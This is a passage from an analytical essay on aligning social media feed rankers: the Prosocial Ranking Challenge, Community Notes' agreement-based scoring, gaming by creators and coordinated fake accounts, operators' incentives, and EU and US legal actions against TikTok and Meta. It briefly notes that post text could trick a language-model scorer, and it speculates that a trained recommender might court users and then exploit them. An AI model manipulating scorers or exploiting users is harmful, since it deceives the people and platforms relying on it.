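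Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on polarization from Diverse Approval alone. Two alternatives had significant effects. Adding posts from 95 credible news organisations with varied politics reduced the polarization index by 0.044 standard deviations. Promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, while demoting insults and outrage, reduced it by 0.042. Promoting the constructive posts without demoting the hostile ones had no significant effect, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish this result from the result of doing both.

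The researchers also call posts with those constructive qualities "bridging", but the classifiers that find them measure tone rather than approval from opponents, and a polite post can be thoroughly partisan. The Challenge therefore gives some support to promoting civil posts and demoting hostile ones, but much less to ranking a feed by agreement between opponents.

People who saw added news, or posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties, reported somewhat worse experiences of the platforms. Combining the promotion of constructive posts with the demotion of hostile ones did not significantly worsen people's experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that the extra news may have upset people, or that the new posts may have displaced posts they valued.

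Other evidence suggests that approval from varied groups is a sign of quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to draw less engagement with bullying and contain more respectful language than comments that appealed to one side.

Ranking by agreement serves the public as its principal, or at least the people on either side of one divide, and uses approval across that divide as its proxy. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still gives each rater a single number for viewpoint, to keep the model from fitting noise. If people split differently over a foreign war than over party politics, one number cannot represent both splits. A note about the war might then seem to have broad support when only one side of the debate about the war approves of it.

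### Who chooses the values

Someone must still choose the values when the measure changes, but part of that choice can move away from the operator. The operator still writes the question in a survey. Sliders let users choose the weights, but the researchers chose the list of values and renamed some of them. Schwartz's "universal concern", for example, became "equality", a word that many Americans associate with one party. A different list could produce a different feed. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that offers 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. The language models that label posts may also be biased towards Western values, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

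Jia and colleagues relied on political scientists' expertise. They say that choosing a wider set of values may call for participation by the people affected. Participation could make such a ranking more legitimate, but citizens who disagree about politics will probably also disagree about which posts threaten democracy.

Ranking by agreement comes closest to Korinek and Balwit's standard of social alignment, which relies only on what society generally agrees on. It requires fewer contested judgements than the other remedies, though somebody must still decide how much agreement is enough. It would therefore be a defensible default for political posts, but nobody has yet shown that it reduces hostility in a real feed.

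Users could also choose among rankings made by different people, as they already can on Bluesky. This suits people with strong preferences, but few people use the controls on other platforms, which suggests that most would keep the default ranking, so it would still matter who chose it.

### Gaming the new measures

Creators learned to attract comments after Facebook's 2018 change, and they could learn to satisfy a new measure. Survey answers are hard to manipulate because creators can't choose who is randomly surveyed. But the operator ranks most posts by predicted answers, so a creator can copy whatever features the model associates with good answers. A politician could add a sentence about compassion to an attack on an opponent. Jia and colleagues warn that someone might also write text that tricks the language model into giving a post a better score.

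Users also exploit controls. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that people on Twitter reported or dismissed posts to help their own account or cause. In response, some platforms limit how much these signals count, or give less weight to users with a record of abusing them.

Agreement across divides is harder to fake than popularity, but it can still be faked. In the example of the two notes, suppose that A's supporters create 100 accounts that rate other notes just as the smaller group does, until the model assigns them a viewpoint of −1. These accounts then all rate A as helpful. Approval on that side rises from 10% to 55% (110 of 200 raters), even though no genuine member of the smaller group has changed their mind. This raises A's iₙ from 0 to 0.225, above B's 0.2.

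The attackers would need patience, and they would have to help many notes they dislike to build that record. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists the defences X has added against such campaigns, including software that looks for groups of accounts that rate notes together, and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note can collect more ratings. Waiting makes manipulation harder but further delays corrections. X began piloting a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after criticism that they appeared too slowly, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions.

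### What large platforms use

Surveys and quality scores are the most widely used of these remedies. YouTube said in 2021 that it predicts survey answers for all users, and Facebook and Instagram have described similar models. Pinterest has published a guide to its use of surveys and quality labels, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, warned that careless ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from". People who have long worked at or studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that it is too simple to say these companies rank only by engagement.

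They have a point, but the companies' accounts do not reveal how much weight the other signals carry. Most of the public evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected also dates from 2023 or earlier, so it shows that operators have built these systems but not how much the systems influence feeds in 2026. X's recent code is more informative. It predicts some negative reactions, such as blocks, but not survey answers.

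Feeds ranked by users' values or by a post's effect on democratic attitudes remain research projects. Jahanbakhsh et al. and Jia et al. built and tested theirs without a platform's help, and neither team reports that a platform has adopted its method. In 2026, X still runs Community Notes on the formula that Wojcik et al. described, but that formula selects the notes that appear under posts, not the posts that appear in the feed.

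## Operators' incentives and the law

Operators could use several of these rankings without waiting for more research. If they still rank mostly by engagement, either they don't know which objective would serve users better, or they know and prefer not to use it. The first case is an alignment problem, but in the second the feed is "aligned with its owner". The fifth premise, that the failure is more than an operator getting what it wants, therefore depends partly on what a better ranking would cost the operator.

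### What a better ranking costs

The economist George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts made people use social media less. If that drop in use lasts, an operator that sells advertising will probably lose revenue. For a company with Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion, a 1% fall in revenue would be $860 million a year.

Other improvements seem to reduce use less. The five alternatives in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge barely changed how long people used each platform. The company results that Cunningham and colleagues collected suggest that quality signals can raise long-term retention, though use may fall at first. Suppose a new ranking lowers use by 0.5% for ten weeks and raises it by 0.2% from then on. The operator needs another 25 weeks to recover the lost use, and a two-week test would detect only the drop. If the operator abandons the ranking after that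 test, it acts against its own interests, which is a failure of direct alignment that better measurement could correct.

But a gain in retention doesn't show that the operator's and users' interests always align. Suppose that raising the weight on quality from 0 to 1 increases retention by 0.3%, and raising it from 1 to 2 reduces retention by 0.2%, while users benefit from both steps. A company that cares only about retention would stay at 0 only if it didn't know that raising the weight was in its own interest. Once at 1, it would be unwilling to go further because it would lose retention.

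Facebook's staff chose a poor measure of good interaction in 2018, and by 2020 Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch a partial remedy if it would materially reduce engagement.

### Why people stay

People who dislike a feed can leave, so an operator that fears losing them has a reason to improve it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured a situation in which this pressure fails. In what they call a collective trap, people use a platform they would prefer did not exist.

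An example with invented amounts shows how this can happen. Suppose a student is $5 worse off when everyone at her university, including her, uses the app than she would be if it didn't exist. If she is the only one not using it, she misses invitations and jokes and is $30 worse off. She would need at least $25 to quit alone, but she would pay up to $5 for everybody to quit together. An economist who asked 100 such students only about quitting alone would conclude that the app gives them $2,500 of value, although they are $500 worse off in total than if it didn't exist.

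This weakens the defence that people keep coming back. In a trap, the app makes staying away worse, so the student may return only to avoid being the one person missing. An operator could also raise retention either by improving the app or by making absence more unpleasant, for instance with notifications about what friends are doing, and the retention figure would not show which.

The trap helps explain why an operator with a bad feed can keep its users, but it is not evidence that a feed is misaligned, because it concerns whether a platform exists rather than how it ranks posts. A student might wish an app didn't exist because of the photographs her classmates put on it, which she would see however the app ranked them.

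### Competing recommenders

If people could change recommenders without leaving their friends, operators might have to compete on ranking quality. Carvalho tested this idea in a simulated network of 1,000 users. Each user either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 point and the defector gains 2. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing better.

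A user with a defecting neighbour can ask a recommender for a replacement. These requests count as engagement, and the share of users who end up cooperating represents the good of society. The two goals conflict because users surrounded by cooperators have no reason to request a replacement. The "aligned" recommender suggests cooperators, while the "engagement" recommender suggests users at random. Under a third rule, called local, users connect to a neighbour of the neighbour they are dropping. Users can also switch recommenders by copying a more successful neighbour.

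The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Recommenders at the start | Users cooperating at the end | Starting majority's final share |
|---|---|---|
| All engagement | 6% | – |
| All local | 0% | – |
| All aligned | 52% | – |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | 47% | 44% |
| 90% local, 10% aligned | 36% | 43% |
| 90% local, 10% engagement | 0% | 93% |

When the aligned recommender started with a tenth of the users, it won more than half of all users against either rival, and cooperation rose. Carvalho concludes that competition generally leaves the simulated society better off. But competition between the local rule and the engagement recommender produced no cooperation, so the benefit came from having a good competitor. A society that used only the aligned recommender did slightly better than one where it competed with a rival.

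The simulation leaves out most of what protects a real operator. Users who switch keep their existing neighbours, including those who use another recommender, so nobody faces the student's choice between a bad app and isolation. The aligned recommender can also see who cooperates, whereas no platform's log records which posts were worth a person's time. The engagement recommender was also a weak competitor. It followed a simple rule because Carvalho, who had trained recommenders to maximise requests on smaller networks, could not train one on a network this large. Carvalho suggests that a trained recommender might treat users well until most had adopted it and then begin to exploit them.

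The result therefore supports competition between rankings on a shared network, as on Bluesky, more than competition between separate platforms. But somebody still has to build a good competing ranking, and most people may never switch from the default.

### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes duties on the largest platforms whether or not users leave. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks, meaning dangers their services pose to the public at large, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that for a feed these duties include assessing whether one video leads to a harmful sequence and whether the platform's safeguards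 interrupt it.

The duty to assess is aimed at operators who never measure a harm and so never have to decide whether to accept it. But an operator can meet the duty with a poor measure. TikTok's 2025 risk report acknowledges that repeated viewing of similar videos may harm people even when every video follows its rules. TikTok's main safeguard is software that avoids recommending a series of such videos. As Isola points out, the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it supports its rating of the remaining risk, "Medium", with figures on videos removed for breaking the rules. Those figures don't measure the harm from repetition. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and a girl could still see five permitted videos about body image in a row.

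The report also gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that includes repetition, dangerous challenges and social comparison, so a regulator can't tell how likely TikTok considered a harmful sequence to be, or for which users.

The Act also gives people a right to a feed that does not use profiling, so posts are not ranked by what the operator has inferred about the user. Such a feed is not personalised, but it can still optimise for engagement. For example, a feed that shows everyone the day's most-liked posts uses no profiling but still rewards whatever attracts likes. People also have to choose this feed, and few change such settings. The Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament want to make recommendations without personalisation the default, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

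### The findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, announced three preliminary findings about feeds. A preliminary finding is the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law. The company can then read the case file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its opinion before the Commission decides.

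The first, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) accuses the company of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also considers TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender, but does not specify how.

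On 10 July the European Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook. According to *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta should switch off autoplay and endless scrolling by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Many rankings would fit that description, including a random order.

According to both findings, the companies had relevant information and didn't use it. If the Commission is right, these operators were unwilling to look at a problem or act on it, which is harder to excuse than not knowing how to write a better objective. Under the Act, the Commission has to show only that the companies failed to assess and reduce a risk. It doesn't have to prove that ranking harmed anyone's health, a question the experiments with feeds left largely open.

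### Viewing time as the wrong signal

The finding of 6 November comes closest to a complaint about the recommender's objective. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and calls this a "rabbit hole". Here the repetition itself may do the harm, whereas the audits of YouTube mostly tested whether recommendations became more extreme.

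The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission objects to the weight TikTok gives to viewing time, which counts for more than a user's explicit request to see less of something. Suppose, with invented scores, that a weight-loss video gains 0.6 because a teenager is likely to watch it to the end and loses 0.4 because the teenager is also likely to press "not interested", for a total of 0.2. A cooking video gains 0.1 for viewing time and 0.05 because the teenager is likely to press "like", for a total of 0.15, so the weight-loss video ranks first. Without viewing time, the totals are −0.4 and 0.05, and the cooking video ranks first.

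The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users say they want, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. The first two changes would alter what the ranker optimises, in line with the argument that viewing time can't separate what people value from what they can't stop watching.

It would also discard useful information. When someone watches a long documentary without pressing any button, the watching is the only sign that they valued it. The remaining signals would also have gaps, and few people use the controls that record explicit preferences.

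Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, supports feeds that use preferences users explicitly signal. She cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour, including some about suicidal thoughts. This is evidence of what the feed recommends, but it can't show how much a different ranking would have helped the children who watch it.

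### What the companies say, and what could follow

TikTok rejects both findings. A spokesperson told Gizmodo in February that the Commission's account was "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that the company would challenge it by every available means. In November, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok said that the Commission had distorted the "platform's architecture" and that the company gave users direct control over what they see. TikTok could help settle this factual dispute by showing how often people who press "not interested" go on to see similar videos.

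Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) says the finding against Meta has a "contestable legal basis" and is better understood as a strategic and symbolic act.

If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. If changing its ranking cut an operator's revenue by 1% a year, the losses would take six years to match the maximum fine. An operator that expects a smaller fine, or a long delay, has less reason to change. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach the first of these findings. Dittmer blames the Act's design, under which companies write their own risk reports and regulators have to prove them inadequate without clear standards. She wants binding design rules that companies must show they meet.

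A case can also end without a fine. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that in December 2025 the Commission closed the advertising transparency part of its TikTok investigation after the company made binding commitments. A similar settlement could change TikTok's feed without the Commission ruling on whether the ranking was unlawful.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their apps. The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., said compulsive use of the apps had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia as a child. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* puts the damages at $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment, with Meta to pay two-thirds. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Meta and Google had tried to have the case dismissed, and both are appealing.

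Punitive damages are usually for conduct worse than carelessness, so the award suggests that the jurors did not think the companies had simply chosen a poor measure in good faith. However, a verdict in one person's case is weak evidence of how a company generally makes decisions.

Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers argued that the apps were badly designed products. Focusing on design instead of content kept the companies from relying on that law. The lawyers complained about algorithmic amplification, but also about beauty filters, constant notifications and endless scrolling, so the verdict does not isolate the effect of ranking.

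Ranking is also the hardest of these features to separate from content. Endless scrolling could keep a child awake whatever the videos were about, but the danger of ranking depends on what it selects. A ranker could fill a feed with videos about self-harm only if users had posted them. A plaintiff who sued over ranking alone would therefore find it harder to keep users' posts out of the argument, and the companies would have a better claim to protection.

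K.G.M.'s case was the first of about 1,600, and lawyers regard it as a test of how juries will respond. If every plaintiff won $6 million, the total would be $9.6 billion, enough to change which rankings are profitable. That outcome is unlikely, since the facts differ from case to case and the appeals could overturn the first verdict. Lawsuits of this kind also need a plaintiff with an identifiable injury, so they offer little remedy when a ranking makes hundreds of millions of people slightly more hostile to one another.

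### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and would apply twelve months after entering into force. Neither the Parliament nor the member states had taken a position by the next day, when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described the proposal in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on protecting minors, are the first EU texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

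The Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) lists four kinds of feature that adults could switch off under Article 17: autoplay and other uninterrupted viewing, notifications unconnected to what the user has done, rewards for using a service more often or at set times, and features that simulate personal relationships. Minors should not have these features. Article 17 exempts traders that the KIDS Act would cover, so its effect on social media depends partly on the final wording of both laws.

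The list does not include ranking. Pausing a feed every twenty posts leaves the posts in the same order, but it might still help users by making the feed less moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense. However, an operator that still ranked by viewing time would have a reason to find posts that kept people scrolling past the pauses, and the feed could become more moreish again.

Other parts of the proposal might reach further. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers, but it is unclear whether a court would count the order of posts as part of an interface. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then protect a decision to keep scrolling much as it protects a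 decision to buy. For breaches of the rules on addictive features, regulators would not have to show that a practice was likely to distort consumers' decisions, according to The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*.

Several members of the Parliament object that the proposal leaves adults to turn off autoplay themselves. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called this a "historic mistake". Since few people change default settings, most adults would probably keep autoplay on. The argument for this approach is that some adults like autoplay and can decide for themselves. A law that turned it off by default would also let them decide, since they could turn it back on with one tap.

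### Product, risk or objective

The table sets out how each case or proposal treats the harm.

| Case or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of the harm | Role of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Preliminary finding | Systemic risk | One of four features |
| Meta, July | Preliminary finding | Systemic risk | One of four features |
| TikTok, November | Preliminary finding | Systemic risk, caused partly by the wrong signals | Central |
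| Los Angeles verdict | Jury verdict, under appeal | Defective design of a product | One of several features |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | Unfair commercial practice | Not among the features users could switch off |

The law can hold an operator responsible for harm without deciding whether it was ignorant of the harm or unwilling to prevent it. A company can be negligent because it didn't know what it should have known, or because it knew and carried on. A duty to reduce systemic risk applies whatever the company wanted. These rules therefore work for the many operators with mixed motives, and they make operators partly responsible for externalities.

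Liability and fines give an operator a reason to want a better objective, but they don't specify what that objective should be. An operator that feared a large fine could improve its ranking or add warnings and time limits that look good in a risk report. Only the November finding offers much guidance to an operator that wants a better objective but doesn't know how to design one, and researchers are still learning to use the signals it recommends.

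### The free-expression objection

PPC Land reports that the US government has criticised the EU's enforcement against technology companies as censorship, and that threats of tariffs have followed. The objection has some force when applied to ranking. TikTok's rules allow the videos in its supposed rabbit holes, and most of them are presumably lawful. A regulator that makes a platform show fewer of these videos reduces their audience without having to ban any of them or prove that any one is harmful. A newspaper editor would rightly resist an official who wanted fewer sad stories on the front page. Some of the videos that lose viewers may be by people recovering from depression, who are talking about it to others who need to hear them.

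Some remedies justify this worry more than others. Switching off autoplay treats every video alike. So does removing viewing time from the ranking formula, although that will help some kinds of post and hurt others. Giving more weight to "not interested" makes the feed follow the user's wishes instead of an official's, and freedom of speech has never included a right to an audience that has asked to hear less. An order to show fewer videos about sadness would be much harder to defend, because officials would be deciding which subjects people see less of.

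The line is less clear in practice. To find out whether TikTok had broken up its rabbit holes, the Commission would have to count how often people still saw several harmful videos in a row, which requires someone to decide which videos are harmful.
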